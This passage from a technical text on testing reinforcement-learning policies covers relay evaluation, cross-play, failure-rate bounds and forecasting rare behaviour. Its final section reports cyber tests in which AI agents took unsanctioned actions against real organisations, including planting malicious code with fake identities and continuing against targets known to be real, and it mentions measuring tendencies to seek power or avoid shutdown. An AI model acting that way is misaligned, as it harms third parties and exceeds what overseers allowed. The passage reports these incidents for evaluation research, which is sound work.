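Comparing actions in the same state shows where policies differ, but the difference may not matter. Two other tests measure the consequences by letting independently trained policies interact. In one, a policy takes over in the middle of another policy's episode. In the other, policies from different runs work together on a task that needs both. Both tests expose a policy to unfamiliar situations created by policies that do the task well, so the tester doesn't have to guess what to change.

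### Taking over from another policy

Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, call the first test relay evaluation. The policy under test takes over from another trained policy, which they call the stranger:

1. Run the stranger for 200 episodes and keep the 100 with the highest returns.
2. Pick five states from each of these episodes, all at least 500 steps before the end.
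3. Reset the simulator to each of the 500 states and let the test policy take over.
4. Count a failure if the simulator ends the episode within 500 steps, usually because the robot has fallen over.
5. Let the stranger continue from its own states too, which gives a reference failure rate.

A state is called controllable if some high-return episode passes through it with enough time steps left for the test. The first two steps of the procedure select such states, so when a policy falls, the cause is rarely an impossible starting position.

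Lan and colleagues trained 160 agents, ten for each combination of four algorithms and four simulated robots. Three of the algorithms, SAC, TD3 and PPO, are widely used. The fourth is a version of PPO that trains agents to withstand small errors in their observations. The table shows how often agents failed when the stranger was trained with the same algorithm but a different seed. Reference rates are in brackets.

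| Robot | SAC | TD3 | PPO | Noise-robust PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 38.0% (0.92%) | 60.5% (0.62%) | 81.6% (3.91%) | 77.0% (0.12%) |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 26.9% (0.78%) | 36.9% (0.31%) | 70.1% (0.00%) | 76.2% (0.64%) |
| Hopper (one leg) | 32.6% (0.37%) | 19.8% (0.53%) | 56.5% (0.85%) | 39.5% (0.01%) |
| Ant (four legs) | 2.7% (0.63%) | 10.0% (1.11%) | 3.5% (1.03%) | 3.8% (1.26%) |

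The Ant robot has four legs and is hard to topple, so it seldom falls even when a policy takes over clumsily. Its low rates therefore don't mean that its policies are more alike.

Some of the failures could come from agents that were weaker to begin with. This is unlikely to explain much of the failure on Humanoid for SAC and PPO, because the standard deviation of the agents' ordinary returns was under 5% of the mean. For TD3 it was 30%, so those agents were not equally trained in the sense used here.

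The results also vary widely around these averages. The 38.0% for SAC on Humanoid has a standard deviation of 33.9 percentage points, while chance in a sample of 500 states would produce only about 2. If the 33.9 is the spread across pairs of agents, as seems likely, some pairs can take over from each other almost perfectly and others nearly always fall. A tester should therefore keep a table of failure rates with a row for each test policy and a column for each stranger. A high row average suggests that the test policy copes badly with unfamiliar states, and a high column average suggests that the stranger's states are hard for the other policies.

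Lan and colleagues checked whether the simulator's criterion for a fall was too strict. They let SAC agents on Humanoid continue after a supposed fall and measured their returns over the 500 steps, which should have been about 2,800. When the agents took over from SAC strangers, 31% of the attempts still earned less than 500. The failure rate was already 21% by 50 steps after the takeover and 31% by 100, so a much shorter test would have detected most of the falls.

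### Why the agents fell

Recordings of the Humanoid agents suggest an explanation. Each agent kept its balance by holding its upper body in a different fixed posture, so an agent that takes over from another has to move the robot into its own posture without losing balance. When Lan and colleagues plotted states from six Humanoid agents, two from each of three algorithms, the states hardly overlapped, even between agents trained with the same algorithm. The agents had the same goal and similar returns but used different strategies, and this affected their performance only when one had to continue from where another left off.

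Training against noisy observations gave little protection. It prepares an agent for small errors around the states it already visits, but another agent's postures are much further from those states. The noise-robust agents did somewhat better than ordinary PPO on Humanoid and Hopper but worse on Walker2d. On Humanoid, they were also the hardest agents to take over from. SAC agents failed on 83.8% of the noise-robust agents' states, compared with 38.0% of the states from other SAC agents. A relay failure rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also reports which agents supplied the states.

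The agents' own value estimates partly predicted failure. On Humanoid, the SAC agents' estimates averaged 590 in their own states. In states from SAC strangers, they averaged 305 where the agent went on to succeed and 103 where it failed. But the estimates varied so widely within each group that many successes and failures had the same estimate, and on Hopper the two averages were 355 and 337. Testers can use low estimates to decide which states to try first, but they still need to run the policy to find out whether it fails.

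### Training on more starting states

Lan and colleagues also tried to make agents better at taking over by starting some training episodes from the states of other trained agents. Using one other agent raised the failure rate on Humanoid with SAC strangers from 38.0% to 55.7%, perhaps because the learner overfitted to that agent's states. Using eight lowered it to 11.4%, but required training those eight first.

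Self-Trajectory Augmentation needs less computation and uses the learner's own past states. A policy changes during training, so states from its earlier episodes can be unfamiliar to it later. About 90% of training episodes start from a saved state that once led to good rewards. To choose each starting state, the method draws five saved states at random and picks the one with the lowest current value estimate. The failure rate fell to 5.8% with the same number of training steps and no loss of ordinary return. Keeping all past experience in the store that SAC learns from helped far less, with a failure rate of 34.1%.

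*Explore-Go* (2024) argues that a policy trained to act well in more of the reachable states is less likely to depend on a correlation that holds only along its usual path.

Each improved agent still ran in its own posture and moved the robot into that posture after taking over. A low relay failure rate therefore shows only that differences between training runs no longer cause falls at a takeover, not that the runs have become alike.

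### Whether such states would arise in use

Lan and colleagues give the example of a self-driving system that takes over from a person mid-journey. When takeovers are part of normal use, the relay failure rate estimates how often the system will fail after taking over, provided the strangers in the test resemble whoever was in control before. Replacing a policy with a retrained version while a machine is running is also a takeover, and a developer can test it by using the old version as the stranger.

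A robot that always starts from a standstill and runs a single policy may never enter the mid-stride postures that another policy produces. A push could throw it off balance, but probably into some other state. A failure rate of 81.6% therefore doesn't predict how often such a robot would fail in use, but it does show that the policy can complete the task from only a small part of the states where the task is possible. That gives the developer a reason to test pushes and slips directly.

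The tester has to set every position and speed exactly, which is easy in a simulator but rarely possible on a physical robot. A policy with memory also needs the observations that led up to the takeover.

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had already tested agents by placing them in chosen states of Amidar, an Atari game in which the player fills in the lines of a grid while avoiding enemies. Some states came from other agents' games, as in relay evaluation, and some from games played by people. Others can't be reached in normal play, such as a starting board with up to four line segments already filled in. Although the filled-in segments bring the player closer to finishing the level, the agent mostly stood still. Relay evaluation can't produce such states, because it only uses states that a stranger agent reached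 by playing.

Their agent consistently overestimated the value of unfamiliar states. This is compatible with the warning signal in the SAC agents, because an agent's estimate can drop in an unfamiliar state and still be too high.

### Pairing policies from different runs

In a cooperative task, a training run usually produces policies for all the players at once, and they learn by playing together. This is self-play. In cross-play, the tester pairs a policy from one run with a policy from another. The scores form a matrix in which J(i,j) is the average score when the first player comes from run i and the second from run j. For S runs, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define two averages:

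self-play = (1/S) Σ J(i,i)

cross-play = (1/(S(S − 1))) Σ J(i,j), over all i ≠ j

In a matrix of scores for every pairing of policies, the self-play score is the average of the diagonal, and the cross-play score is the average of everything else. A large gap between them means the policies rely on habits that only their training partners share. A weak policy also scores badly with others, but its self-play score is low too.

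*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the gap with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating. They score only if they choose the same lever. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. In self-play, a pair settles on one of the nine and always scores 1. Players from two separate runs match only one time in nine, so they average 0.11. They would score 0.9 if both chose the tenth lever, the only one that stands out, but self-play never leads them to it.

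The choice among the nine levers is an arbitrary convention. If convention k arises in a share pₖ of training runs, two runs share a convention with probability Σ pₖ². With nine equally common conventions, the probability is 9 × (1/9)², or 0.11. If one convention arises in 90% of runs and another in 10%, the probability is 0.82. A tester with five runs would then have a 59% chance of missing the rarer convention, in which case the matrix would show no gap.

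### Conventions in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They give each other hints about colour or rank and try to play the cards in order, for a maximum of 25 points. A hint can also carry a private meaning. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of hinting "blue" to tell a partner to play the first card from the left. The rules treat all colours alike, so another training run can settle on a different code.

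Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with each of four methods, which are built from three components. The first, SAD, is a standard self-play method for the game. The second, card prediction, also trains agents to predict whether a card is playable. The third, Other-Play, randomly relabels the colours for each player during training, so a code that depends on a particular colour stops working. The last column leaves out the agent that did worst with the others.

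| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

The four methods score about the same in self-play, but their cross-play scores range from 2.52 to 22.07. In one pair of SAD agents, one agent used a certain colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

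The last column shows how much one odd policy can affect the average. With card prediction, removing a single agent raises the average from 17.65 to 21.09, which implies that this agent averaged only about half a point with the other eleven. All twelve scored close to 24 in self-play, so its self-play score would not have identified it as unusual.

The twelve agents differed in network design as well as seed, so the seed alone may not explain these gaps. When only the seed differed, a released self-play agent scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with other agents. Hu and colleagues had picked this agent for its cross-play score, so a typical agent may lose more than 3 points.

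### Seeds and separate implementations

Developers who build agents independently also write different code, so Wolski and colleagues tested whether pairing policies from different seeds is a fair substitute for pairing policies from different implementations. They trained 176 policies with Other-Play in the Yokai Learning Environment, a newer alternative to Hanabi, using 22 variants of the code with eight seeds each. They discarded the 11 variants with poor self-play scores. The remaining policies scored an average of 4.89 with partners from the same variant and 4.85 with partners from another.

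The seeds were therefore a reasonable substitute here, although a small gap is possible because the 95% interval for the first average runs from 4.61 to 5.17. The study covers one game and one method. Wolski and colleagues also cite a 2025 finding by Forkel and colleagues that training settings, such as how strongly an algorithm encourages random actions, can considerably affect cross-play.

Eight policies form 28 pairs, but the results from these pairs are not independent, because each policy appears in seven of them. In one variant, three of the eight seeds produced noticeably weaker policies, and 18 of the 28 pairs include at least one of them. To get valid error bars, Wolski and colleagues use each policy in only one pair per variant.

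### Held-out partners

Partners from the same training procedure may share the habits it produces. A tester can instead build a separate set of partners and never train on them, as with held-out levels. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) does this for games with up to 16 players. The tested agents have trained in the physical environment, but some of the other players are new to them. These new players are a minority in some tests and the majority in others, where the tested agents have to fit in with their conventions.

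In a game where cooperation is worthwhile only if the other player also cooperates, agents trained on the group's shared reward did about as well in training as self-interested ones. With held-out partners, the shared-reward agents scored closer to random play, because they had learned only to cooperate and uncooperative partners exploited them.

Melting Pot also has a test that fills every position with copies of one policy. In a game about running chemical reactions, one method did well in training but badly in this test, because some of its agents had specialised and depended on others to do the rest of the work.

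*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the suite to more than 250 tests. In one cooking test, an agent that moved at random beat every trained agent, because it stayed out of the way of competent partners while the trained agents interfered. A good score with held-out partners can therefore reflect the partners' skill, so a tester needs a random or idle agent as a baseline. The paper averages three training runs per method, but a tester comparing equally trained policies would have to keep the runs separate.

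### Unit tests for behaviour

An average over partners can also hide rare failures. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) borrow unit tests from software engineering, where programmers write down unusual inputs and the correct result for each. They use Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) describes the game as significantly underspecified, because many joint plans earn similar returns.

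Each test sets up a situation in which the right response is obvious to a person. For example, the agent should take over its partner's tasks if the partner stops moving, and should move if it is blocking the partner's path. Knott and colleagues vary details such as the positions of objects, since these can change a learned policy's behaviour, and run each test 50 times.

None of the trained agents scored above 65%. A hand-designed planning agent scored 86% on tests of unusual states and 95% on memory-free tests of unusual partners, so the tests were not unreasonably hard. Starting training episodes from states in human games improved the test scores, but the average reward with 20 validation partners stayed the same or fell, so a developer who looked only at that reward would have missed the improvement.

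The results list the pass rates for each equally trained policy, and so show the kinds of situation where the policies perform differently. But someone has to think of each situation, and Knott and colleagues stress that even a perfect score would not prove an agent robust.

### The variety a population contains

Partners and strangers can reveal only the weaknesses that their own behaviour triggers. If every run in the lever game happened to choose the same lever, cross-play would be perfect, but a newcomer who chose a different lever would still earn nothing.

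The difference can be large in Hanabi. The released agent that scored 20.99 with its counterparts averaged 9.15 with 20 people from a board game club. An Other-Play agent averaged 15.75 with the same people, also well below its method's cross-play scores. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports a similar drop in three-player Hanabi, where Other-Play agents scored 23.98 in self-play, 17.36 in cross-play and 12.18 with bots that imitate human players.

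Adding more policies helps only if they behave in new ways. Lan and colleagues found that the benefit of training on other agents' states levelled off at eight agents on Humanoid, and they suspect that even 16 could not cover all the ways of running. They also tried strangers trained with randomly chosen settings, keeping the best ten of 40, but this made the test easier. SAC agents failed on 16.6% of these strangers' states, compared with 38.0% for ordinary SAC strangers, possibly because the new strangers moved more slowly.

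A developer can widen the range of states and partners by adding policies deliberately trained to differ, opponents trained to win, or recordings of people. The developer should keep some of these out of training entirely, as with held-out levels.

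## How much of deployment the tests can cover

Tests that use held-out levels, perturbation suites, searches or unfamiliar partners each cover only some situations. What a developer can conclude from a clean result therefore depends on how the tested situations compare with those the policy will meet in use. This is easiest to work out when the two match exactly.

### Tests drawn from deployment

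Suppose a tester can draw independent episodes from the deployment distribution, and the policy fails in a share p of them. The chance of n episodes without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a policy completes n test episodes without failing, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, where 3 approximates −ln 0.05. After 1,000 clean episodes, the bound is about 0.3%, so the policy could still fail about 3,000 times in a million episodes. One failure in the n episodes raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

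*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this calculation to self-driving cars. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

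Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. To estimate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive until about 96 people had died. That would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Testing for more common events takes far less driving. About 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

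Rare failures also make it hard to rank equally trained policies, as with the driving agents that Uesato and colleagues tested. A tester needs about 235,000 episodes per policy to reliably tell a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 from one of 2 in 10,000.

Pooling the results of several policies can hide a bad one. If ten policies each complete 100 episodes without failing, the 1,000 episodes put an upper bound of about 0.3% on their average failure rate. But one policy could still fail in 3% of episodes if the other nine never fail.

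The bound also requires independent episodes. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 episodes in 20 mazes, and the maze alone determines whether the policy fails. The tester then has 20 independent results, and the upper bound is 14%.

Developers usually know things about a policy beyond its test results. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, describes joint work revisiting Kalra and Paddock's problem and argues that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on confidence beforehand. For example, suppose a policy fails either once in 1,000 episodes or once in 100,000, and the developer considers both rates equally likely. After 1,000 clean episodes, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to 27%. If that probability starts at 10%, it falls to 4%.

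### When deployment differs from testing

An engineer on a mailing list calculated that a million miles would be enough to show that autonomous cars match the human crash rate. Thomas (2016), writing on the same list in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, added that the test cars would have to drive "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human drivers. Tests rarely meet this condition, but the tester can still derive a weaker bound.

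Let P(θ) be the probability of situation θ in testing, Q(θ) its probability in deployment, and f(θ) the policy's chance of failing in that situation. Suppose every situation the tests can produce is at most c times as likely in deployment as in testing.

1. The failure rate in deployment is the sum of Q(θ)f(θ) over all situations.
2. Split this sum into the situations that the tests can produce and those they can't. Call the set of situations they can't produce U.
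3. Outside U, Q(θ) is at most cP(θ). This part of the sum is therefore at most c times the sum of P(θ)f(θ), which is the failure rate in testing.
4. Inside U, the policy might always fail, so this part is at most Q(U), the probability that deployment produces a situation in U.

Adding the two parts gives

deployment failure rate ≤ c × test failure rate + Q(U)

With 1,000 tests without a failure, c = 10 and Q(U) = 5%, the bound is 10 × 0.3% + 5%, or 8%. A million such tests would lower it only to 5.003%, because more tests of the same kind don't change Q(U). The true failure rate may be far lower, since it reaches the bound only if the policy fails everywhere in U and its other failures all occur in situations that are c times as frequent in deployment as in the tests.

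A tester can limit c by choosing what to test. Suppose deployment is an unknown mixture of ten weather conditions, and the tester gives each condition a tenth of the tests. Even if deployment consists entirely of one condition, that condition is only ten times as frequent as in testing, so c is at most 10. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the deployment failure rate is at most about 0.3% for any mixture, provided that the situations within each condition have the same frequencies in testing and deployment.

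The derivation assumes that f(θ) is the same in testing and deployment, which can be false if θ leaves out something important. For example, θ might describe a maze's walls but not its floor. If the floor is icy only in deployment, the policy can fail far more often there than in testing, even if each θ is equally frequent in both.

#### Situations the tests can't produce

Coverage, the share of the deployment distribution that the tests give evidence about, is at most 1 − Q(U). Estimating Q(U) requires data from deployment, because the tests never produce a situation in U. If a developer logs m independent situations from a trial deployment and none is in U, Q(U) is at most about 3/m at 95% confidence.

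This estimate applies only while deployment stays the same. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that data from a beta test can partly correct for differences between evaluation and deployment, but not for changes over time. For instance, a warehouse may start stocking transparent boxes after the trial ends, people may change their behaviour once they know how a robot reacts, and a competitor may look for situations the trial did not include.

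The developer also has to recognise a situation in U when it appears in the log. This is easy if U means loads above 5 kg and the robot weighs every load. It is much harder if the log contains only camera images and nobody has thought to check for the relevant difference.

In a closed environment such as a board game, the rules define every possible situation, so a tester can work out what the tests leave out. No rules define every situation in an open-ended deployment, so the developer can't calculate Q(U). Assuming that Q(U) is small means assuming that the tests already include nearly everything that matters.

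### Combinations of conditions

Even when the tester can list every relevant factor, testing every combination of values soon becomes impossible as factors are added. If ten factors, such as lighting, load and friction, have five values each, there are 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. At one second per combination, testing one policy would take 113 days, and testing ten policies one after another would take more than three years. With 20 factors, testing a single policy would take about three million years.

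A small sample can still reveal many faults, because a fault may depend on only a few of the factors. Suppose a policy fails whenever certain factors take particular values, whatever the others are. The table shows the probability that 1,000 random settings would include such a combination at least once.

| Factors that must match | Frequency of the combination | Chance that 1,000 tests include it |
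|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 25 | almost 100% |
| 3 | 1 in 125 | 99.97% |
| 4 | 1 in 625 | 80% |
| 5 | 1 in 3,125 | 27% |
| 10 | 1 in 9,765,625 | 0.01% |

The 1,000 tests cover only about 0.01% of the settings, but they will almost certainly expose any fault that depends on two or three factors. They will usually miss a fault that depends on five, and if deployment keeps those five factors at the values that trigger it, the policy will fail every time.

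Situations that unfold over time have many more combinations. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes a traffic simulation in which each of the eight cars nearest the test vehicle has 33 possible actions every tenth of a second. That gives about 1.4 trillion combinations of actions at each step. Most of these are harmless, and Feng and colleagues argue that the combination of rare dangerous events and many variables makes validation so difficult.

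### What an unsuccessful search proves

A search algorithm can find a failure that random testing would almost certainly miss. But if it finds no failure, its tests don't give the 3/n bound on the failure rate, because the algorithm doesn't draw them from the deployment distribution.

Testing only difficult situations can give a stronger bound on the overall failure rate if we assume the policy fails only in those situations. Suppose all of a policy's failures occur on ice, and ice makes up 1% of deployment. After 1,000 clean tests drawn at random from the icy situations, the failure rate is at most about 0.3% on ice and 0.003% overall. Ordinary random testing would need 100,000 clean episodes for the same bound. The improvement depends entirely on the policy never failing off the ice, which these tests can't check.

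Jones and colleagues give two reasons why an optimiser can miss a behaviour. It may search the wrong set of inputs, as when θ leaves out where the cheese is, or it may stop before finding the best solution, as some of the trained Go opponents probably did.

A tester can measure how sensitive a search is by planting faults, for example by training 20 policies to fail in a known but unusual situation and then running the search on each. If the search finds the fault in 16 of them, finding nothing in a new policy is moderate evidence that the policy has no fault of this kind, but much weaker evidence about faults unlike the planted ones.

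To prove that a policy never fails within a set of situations, a tester must either test every situation or show that neighbouring situations have similar outcomes. If they do, results from a grid of tests could also apply to the situations between its points. But outcomes can change abruptly with ice, collisions or sensor delays, and a grid over ten factors is as large as the list of settings above.

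An unsuccessful search is more useful when the main concern is an attacker. If a search with a realistic budget finds nothing, an attacker with similar methods and resources will probably need luck or a better method to succeed.

### Weighting rare failures

Uesato and colleagues' weighted estimates are an example of importance sampling. They used it to choose starting situations, while Feng and colleagues applied it to other drivers' actions during an episode. Most of the surrounding cars drive normally, but at selected moments one of them makes a dangerous manoeuvre with a probability a neural network has learned.

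The weight of a test episode is Q(x)/P(x), where x is everything that happens in the episode, Q(x) is its probability in ordinary traffic and P(x) is its probability in the test. The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed episodes divided by the total number of test episodes. If a car cuts in sharply in one of every 10,000 ordinary episodes but one of every ten test episodes, and nothing else differs, each crash that follows a cut-in counts as 0.001 of a crash.

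Feng and colleagues compared this method with ordinary traffic simulation over 400 metres of a two-lane highway.

| | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per episode, before weighting | 0.000000158 | 0.00321 |
| Episodes needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30% | 190 million | 91,000 |

After weighting, the estimate from the trained traffic matched the ordinary crash rate. The average crash in the trained traffic counted as about 1/20,000 of a crash, so a tester who left out the weights would have overestimated the crash rate by a factor of about 20,000.

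Nearly every moment of ordinary driving is safe, so a network trained on all of it gets very little useful information. Feng and colleagues therefore discard the moments with no danger of a crash and train on the rest. When they trained a network to cause as many crashes as possible, discarding these moments removed 99.3% of the time steps. The network learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the data made no progress.

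Tests that produce more crashes don't necessarily give a better estimate. In one experiment, Feng and colleagues also used the network they were training to choose which episodes to collect. The tests produced substantially more crashes, but the weighted estimate was too low. Collecting the episodes with a separate, fixed policy avoided this problem.

The same trained traffic also gave an accurate estimate for a second driving system, again with about a thousandth of the usual tests. A tester could therefore perhaps reuse this traffic for several equally trained policies. But if one policy has an unusual weakness that the trained traffic rarely provokes, a limited number of tests will usually underestimate that policy's failure rate. Running some ordinary episodes for every policy could reveal the more common weaknesses of this kind.

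Calculating the weights also requires knowing Q(x). Feng and colleagues estimated it from large sets of driving data, which few other applications have. If an event never appears in the data, a model built from the data may give it a probability of zero, and any crash it caused in testing would then have a weight of zero. Importance sampling greatly reduces the number of tests needed for known situations, but it does not reduce Q(U).

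### Extrapolating to rarer behaviour

Importance sampling still needs the tests to produce some failures. Jones and colleagues forecast behaviour that may not have appeared in testing at all. They studied language models, which usually choose their words partly at random, so even a query that the model nearly always refuses may have a small chance of getting a harmful answer. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability, p. The method has four steps:

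1. Estimate p for each query in the test set, either by sampling many answers or by computing the probability of a particular harmful answer.
2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p).
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the much smaller share that corresponds to the worst query in deployment, and convert the score back into a probability.

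On this line, −log p shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in the number of queries. In the made-up example below, the factor is 0.75. The tester measures the first two rows and forecasts the rest.

| Queries | Typical p of the worst query | −log₁₀ p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 4 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.56% | 2.25 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.1% | 1.69 |

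Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries asking for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their combinations of test and deployment size, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

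Jones and colleagues also generated 100,000 sets of instructions that give a model different roles, such as a medical assistant, and measured how often the model chose to seek power or avoid shutdown in multiple-choice questions. The forecast for the worst set of instructions was off by an average of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. They caution that a model's answers to such questions may not reflect what it does in more open-ended tasks.

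Risk depends on the number of queries as well as on the worst one. If a model answers 100,000 queries and each has a 1 in 30,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is about 96%, even though no single query would look dangerous in testing.

A tester could try the same method on reinforcement learning policies by replacing queries with starting situations and estimating the chance of failure in each. This would work only if the outcome depends on chance. A deterministic policy in a deterministic simulator either always fails from a given start or never does, so a test set without failures would give the tester nothing to extrapolate from. The tester would need a continuous measure, such as how close a robot came to falling, and would have to check that its extreme values follow a predictable curve.

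Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and their simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the test sets. The forecast can also fail if the ten highest scores don't represent the extremes. Suppose a policy has a slight tendency to stumble on ordinary ground and always falls on ice, but the tests include no ice. The line fitted to those scores would then describe only the stumbles, even if it fit them well.

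### Proofs about a model of the environment

Model checking, which distinguished the taxi policies exactly, avoids sampling. But it needs a formal model that lists the possible states and the probability of every transition between them. The full model of the small taxi task that Gross and colleagues used has 72,064 states and 335,544 transitions. Each added variable multiplies the number of states, and they acknowledge that full models can be too large to load into memory.

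The software adds only the states that a policy can reach, so the looser combination of five policies required 6,209 states instead of 72,064. It still needs a description of what each action can lead to. For a robot in a home, that would mean specifying how every object, person and pet might respond.

Model checking gives a proof about the model, so any error in the model can make the result wrong for the real environment. If the model leaves out a situation that occurs in use, that situation belongs to U, just as if a test suite had left it out. Model checking is therefore most useful for parts of a system with precise rules, such as the steps a controller must follow before it opens a valve.

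### Language model agents

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train large language models as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a web browser. These agents can encounter almost anything a person can write or a computer can display, so Q(U) is especially hard to estimate. Developers could at least repeat the training to see which behaviours differ between runs, but each run of a large model is expensive.

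Ramanauskas and Şimşek consider their 512-agent experiment infeasible on frontier models. They warn that an explanation of one trained model's behaviour may no longer hold after retraining with a different seed. They cite 2021 work by Sellam and colleagues, in which some of the language models trained with different seeds were clear outliers on a test of gender bias. Those models were larger than the maze agents but far smaller than today's frontier models.

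Repeating only the reinforcement learning stage, starting each time from the same pretrained model, takes less compute than repeating all of the training. If that stage uses a tenth of the training compute, nine extra runs add 90% to the total instead of 900%. The three runs in *WinDOM*, which started from one checkpoint, show that this is practical for some models, although their similar accuracy on fixed tests doesn't rule out different behaviour in unfamiliar situations. As with Cowling's pretrained robot policies, such runs also can't show how much the behaviour depends on the pretraining.

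#### Unsanctioned actions in cyber tests

Most published tests of language model agents run the same trained model many times. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave seven models a cybersecurity challenge, with 122 runs in total. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 10 runs in which agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

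| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The runs were not independent. One agent left accounts, files and instructions online, and later agents found and used them, so a single unusual run may have led to several others. This makes an ordinary error bar around 10 in 122 unreliable. It also makes the p-value for the difference between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol (p = 0.02) unreliable, because that is the probability of chance producing such a large difference if the runs were independent.

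The models also had different developers and training procedures. AISI did not compare equally trained policies, so these results don't show how much Mythos 5 would vary if Anthropic retrained it with another seed.

The tests also don't show how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off safety filters that the public versions normally have. In some runs, a mistake in the task's instructions also led the agent to treat exceeding the task's limits as the only way to succeed. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely the behaviour is in other contexts.

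The testers discovered the behaviour only because a security monitor detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. They would have missed it if they had recorded only whether the agent solved the challenge. A clean result in an open-ended task therefore means only that nobody recognised a failure, and the 3/n bound applies only to the kinds of failure the tester can detect.

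A much larger review found a far lower rate, but it counted different kinds of action under different conditions, so the two rates can't be compared directly. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026), Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own cybersecurity runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation. At that rate, about 1 in 47,000, a tester running 1,000 episodes would have a 98% chance of seeing no incident.

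Anthropic told the models in its tests that they had no internet access, but a configuration error connected them to real systems. One model recognised that its targets were real and continued, another persuaded itself that they were simulated, and a third, the newest, stopped. These models were not equally trained, but their differences appeared in a situation the test's designers had thought impossible.
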